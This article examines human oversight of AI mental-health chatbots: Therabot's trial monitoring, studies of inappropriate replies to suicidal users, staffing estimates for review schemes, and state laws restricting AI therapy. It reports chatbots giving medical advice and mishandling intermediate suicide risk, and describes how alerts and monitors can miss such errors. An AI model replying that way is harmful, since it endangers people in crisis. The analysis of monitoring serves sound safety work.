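Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial did not test that comparison, because nobody in it was assigned to a human therapist. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot, which may have affected how they rated their symptoms. They were volunteers who were open to using AI, and about 60% had a university degree. Eight weeks is too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

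### Therabot's monitors

Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. They also intervened when a participant seemed to be in danger, and the app had a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

According to C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by a Dartmouth research centre, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected the chatbot, Therabot, 13 times, for example because it had given medical advice. About 101 people used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened or made a correction roughly once for every 940 messages.

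That is a low rate, but it doesn't show how safe Therabot would have been alone, because staff monitored every user. If nobody had called, one of the 15 people in danger might have come to serious harm, or all 15 might have been fine. The safety record reflects both the chatbot and its monitors, just as Doctronic's record in phase one partly reflects the physicians who check its renewals.

The 13 corrections also include only the errors that staff noticed and considered serious enough to correct. Jacobson said that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions had followed best practice. If the trial version had followed it exactly 90% of the time and answered each message once, about 2,600 of its 26,000 replies would have fallen short. It probably did better than that, and many lapses would be too minor to correct. But the gap between 2,600 and 13 is so large that someone should have tested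 whether the monitors caught planted errors.

Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate "fully autonomously in mental health". He thought a study team had to be able to intervene, possibly right away. Dartmouth's July 2026 update, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, repeats the warning that without clinician oversight, such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

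### Later trials and suicidal users

Other trials have not tested the chatbot separately from its safeguards either. Campellone (2025) compared two versions of the Woebot chatbot in 160 adults, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. The generative version had automated guardrails, and the researchers monitored safety. But the trial lasted only two weeks and excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intent or had attempted suicide in the past year, so it provides little evidence about the users for whom supervision matters most.

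A British study examined a different division of work, in which therapists led group therapy and patients could use an AI tool between sessions. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement in Group Therapy* that patients who used the tool attended more sessions and recovered more often than those who used ordinary worksheets. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the tool's users may have been more motivated. The arrangement has a safety advantage, though, because a therapist who meets the group regularly can notice a patient getting worse even if the software does not.

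Researchers can test dangerous situations without involving patients. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages that called for a careful response. In one, a person mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. Language models replied inappropriately about 20% of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists.

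Chatbots seem to have the most trouble with questions of intermediate suicide risk. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions clinicians had rated very low risk and never directly answered the very high-risk ones. The three chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the risk levels in the middle.

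Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may do much better. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had raised its score on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91%. The company's clinical experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. Staff who monitor a therapy chatbot will probably disagree about borderline replies too, so the service needs written rules for when staff should step in.

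These studies tested chatbots' replies but not the staff who supervise the chatbots. No published trial appears to have compared the same therapy chatbot with and without human monitors.

### Staffing a service with 10,000 conversations a day

Therabot's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people each kind of supervision would need. Its users were active on an average of 24 days. If each active day counts as one conversation, a typical conversation lasted 15 minutes and contained about 11 messages from the user. Staff intervened over safety in 0.6% of conversations and corrected the chatbot in 0.5%. A service with 10,000 daily conversations would then have about 62 safety concerns and 54 replies to correct each day.

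The table assumes that each reviewer can read for six hours per shift. It also assumes an alert system that detects 90% of safety concerns and wrongly flags 2% of other conversations. Both percentages are guesses.

| Supervision | Time per item | Hours a day | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 108,000 replies before sending | 20 seconds | About 600 | About 100 |
| Watch every conversation live | 15 minutes, five conversations at once | About 515 | About 86 |
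| Read every conversation afterwards | 3 minutes | 500 | About 83 |
| Read 255 conversations with risk alerts | 5 minutes | 21 | About 4 |
| Read a random 5% afterwards | 3 minutes | 25 | About 4 |

Covering seven days a week would require about 40% more staff than the last column shows. Contacting users takes extra time under any arrangement. If each of the 62 people at risk needs half an hour, contacting them adds about 31 hours a day, more than it takes to read all the alerts.

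Reviewers who read every reply before it is sent also have to keep up with patients in real time. The chatbot would produce an average of 75 replies a minute, and more at busy times, and Therabot's users sometimes wrote more in the middle of the night. Even with 100 reviewers, patients could be left waiting if too many reviewers worked during the day.

Risk alerts would cut the reading time by about 96%, but they would miss six of the 62 safety concerns each day, or more than 2,000 a year. They also could not detect suicidal users who never mention it. About 200 of the 255 alerts would be false, so reviewers might start to dismiss them, as doctors do with alerts from prescribing software. If the system wrongly flagged 10% of safe conversations instead of 2%, reviewers would need 87 hours a day to read about 1,050 alerts.

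An alert for suicidal users would also miss most of the chatbot's own mistakes. A user who receives bad advice about her medicine may log off without triggering the alert. A random 5% sample would contain only about three of the 54 conversations that need a correction.

A company could test how well its alert system detects safety concerns before relying on it. Staff would read every conversation, as they did in the Therabot trial, without knowing which ones the software had flagged. At Therabot's rate, about 16,000 conversations would contain 100 safety concerns, enough to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. The reading would take about 800 hours, less than the staff time needed to read two days of conversations at a service of this size.

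### Collaborative care

Psychiatrists have supervised care at a distance for decades. In collaborative care, a patient with depression stays with her family doctor, and a care manager, often a nurse, contacts her regularly, records her symptom scores, and may provide brief therapy. A psychiatrist who never meets most of the patients reviews the care manager's caseload, usually every week, and recommends changes for those who are not improving.

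The best-known trial, *Collaborative Care Management of Late-Life Depression in the Primary Care Setting* (Unützer, Katon and colleagues, 2002), followed 1,801 people aged 60 or over at 18 American clinics. After a year, depression symptoms had at least halved in 45% of patients with collaborative care and 19% of those with usual care. *Collaborative care for depression and anxiety problems* (Archer, Bower and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 79 trials with more than 24,000 participants. It found a smaller average benefit, about a third of a standard deviation in the first six months, but improvements lasted up to two years.

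This is much stronger evidence than any therapy chatbot has. It shows that patients can do well when a specialist reviews only some cases and sees none of the conversations. It also seems to matter that the psychiatrist focuses on patients whose scores have not improved. In *Unpacking Collaborative Care for Depression* (2016), Bao, Druss and colleagues found that patients who had not improved after eight weeks were more likely to improve later if a psychiatrist reviewed their case within the next month. The researchers did not assign these reviews at random, so other differences in care may explain part of the result.

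An AI therapy service could copy the regular scores and the caseload review. If its users resembled Therabot's, who were active on 24 of 56 days, 10,000 daily conversations would come from about 23,000 people. If a quarter of them were not improving and a psychiatrist spent ten minutes a month on each, the reviews would take about 32 hours of psychiatrists' time a day. That is a lot, but far less than reading every conversation would take.

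The care manager's role is harder to automate because she talks with the patient, notices when something is wrong and raises it with the psychiatrist even if the score looks fine. If a chatbot takes over those conversations, the psychiatrist loses the person best placed to question the score. The trials therefore support using AI to help a care manager more than using it to replace one.

### Asynchronous telepsychiatry

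Asynchronous telepsychiatry is closer to reviewing a transcript. A trained interviewer records a video interview with the patient at her usual clinic. A psychiatrist later watches the recording, reads the patient's records and sends recommendations to her family doctor, who remains responsible for treatment.

Yellowlees, Parish and colleagues (2021) compared recorded interviews with live video appointments in *Clinical Outcomes of Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Telepsychiatry in Primary Care*. They randomly assigned 184 patients with non-urgent psychiatric conditions to one of the two methods, and psychiatrists assessed each patient every six months for up to two years. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them after six or 12 months. The result suggests that a psychiatrist can give useful advice without speaking to the patient, but it does not prove that the two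 methods are equally good, because the researchers designed the trial to test whether recorded interviews were better.

The recording captures the patient's voice and appearance, which a text chat does not. An AI service could ask patients to record a short video interview every month or two, with the same questions each time so that the psychiatrist could compare the answers. A person should probably conduct the first interviews, because the trial used trained interviewers who could follow up on a strange answer.

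Neither older model was designed for emergencies. Both depend on a local clinic that knows the patient and can act on the psychiatrist's advice. Someone who found Therabot through an advertisement may have no such clinic, and almost 75% of its users were receiving no other treatment. A service for people like them would need its own crisis staff as well as any psychiatrist who reviews the caseload.

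### State laws on AI therapy

Several states bar AI from conducting therapy, while others mainly regulate what a chatbot may claim to be. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| State | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada (AB 406) | Companies may not offer AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care; clinicians may use AI only for administrative support | In force since July 2025 |
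| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may assist them but not communicate with patients as a therapist | Signed August 2025 |
| Maine (LD 2082) | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy | Enacted 2026 |
| Nebraska (LB 525) | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not present themselves as professional mental health care | Enacted April 2026 |
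| California (SB 903) | Would have limited AI in psychotherapy mainly to support tasks | Vetoed 30 September 2026 |

The law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) describes the Maine and Nebraska laws as part of a wave that followed Illinois's law. Utah passed a less restrictive law in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data.

The Illinois law would probably prohibit a service like Therabot even if a psychiatrist read every conversation afterwards, because it restricts who talks to the patient, regardless of supervision. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which compares several states' laws, the Illinois law allows AI to do "supplementary" work such as keeping notes or tracking progress, but not therapeutic communication.

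Nevada's law goes further by including psychiatry in its definition of mental health care. The text of the law that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences reproduces also sets fines of up to $15,000 per violation for companies. Software that renews antidepressant prescriptions, as Legion has permission to do in Utah, would therefore probably be illegal in Nevada.

But Nevada bans only AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide such care. A general-purpose chatbot can escape the ban if its company does not present it as a source of professional care. So a person in Nevada who wants to talk to an AI about depression could use a general chatbot that no clinician monitors, but not a purpose-built one with staff on call. Many people at risk already use chatbots. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* cites an estimate that 1.2 million chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent.

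### California's veto

LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that SB 903 passed its final votes 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. The two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so supporters now need a new bill.

The April version would have barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or judging how urgent a patient's symptoms were. It would have allowed AI to generate diagnoses and treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. It had an exception for direct conversations with patients if the product followed federal guidance for low-risk wellness products or clinical support software and complied with federal privacy law.

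Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, argued that AI lacks a therapist's judgement and "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional". Joy Alafia, who heads the state's association of marriage and family therapists, said in a statement from Padilla's office that chatbots can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or validate a patient when she needs guidance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) raised the concern that people relied too much on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight.

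These are strong reasons to restrict unsupervised chatbots but weaker reasons to prohibit supervised ones, because a company can employ licensed staff who are responsible for intervening. The ban on judging urgency could also have made supervision harder, because a risk alert is software that judges whether a conversation is urgent. Without alerts, the service in the earlier example would need about 83 reviewers a day instead of four.

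The main argument for AI therapy is access. Jacobson said that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Therapists and developers interviewed in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026) also thought AI could be useful as a support tool. But the shortage strengthens the case for AI only if the service helps people and has enough staff to respond when they are in danger. If a company hired too few monitors to save money, it would reach more people but protect them less.

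Governor Newsom objected to the bill's breadth, including its requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited more work on protecting professional judgement and signed a narrower bill, AB 1979, instead. That law bars AI from "independently" performing work reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect their clinicians' judgement.

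Companies and regulators could disagree about what "independently" means for therapy chatbots. A company could say that its chatbot does not act independently because staff read its conversations. A regulator could reply that staff read each answer only after the patient has. The same disagreement could arise over risk alerts, which would show a clinician fewer than 3% of conversations.

Enforcement would have been difficult under SB 903 too. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences expected about 150 more complaints a year about the professionals it licenses and asked for a half-time analyst to handle them. The Board could not tell which licensing board would be responsible for a chatbot that did not state whether it was practising psychology, counselling or medicine.

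California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children sue if they suffer actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit could examine how quickly a company responds to a suicidal user, which a rule about who may call themselves a therapist does not cover.

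Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with retaliation against clinicians who override an AI's advice. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to settle questions about clinical standards. In supervised therapy, a monitor who often interrupts the chatbot costs the company money and annoys some users, which may give the company a reason to retaliate. AB 1979 protects the monitor's judgement in general terms, but only in health facilities, and a therapy app may not be one.
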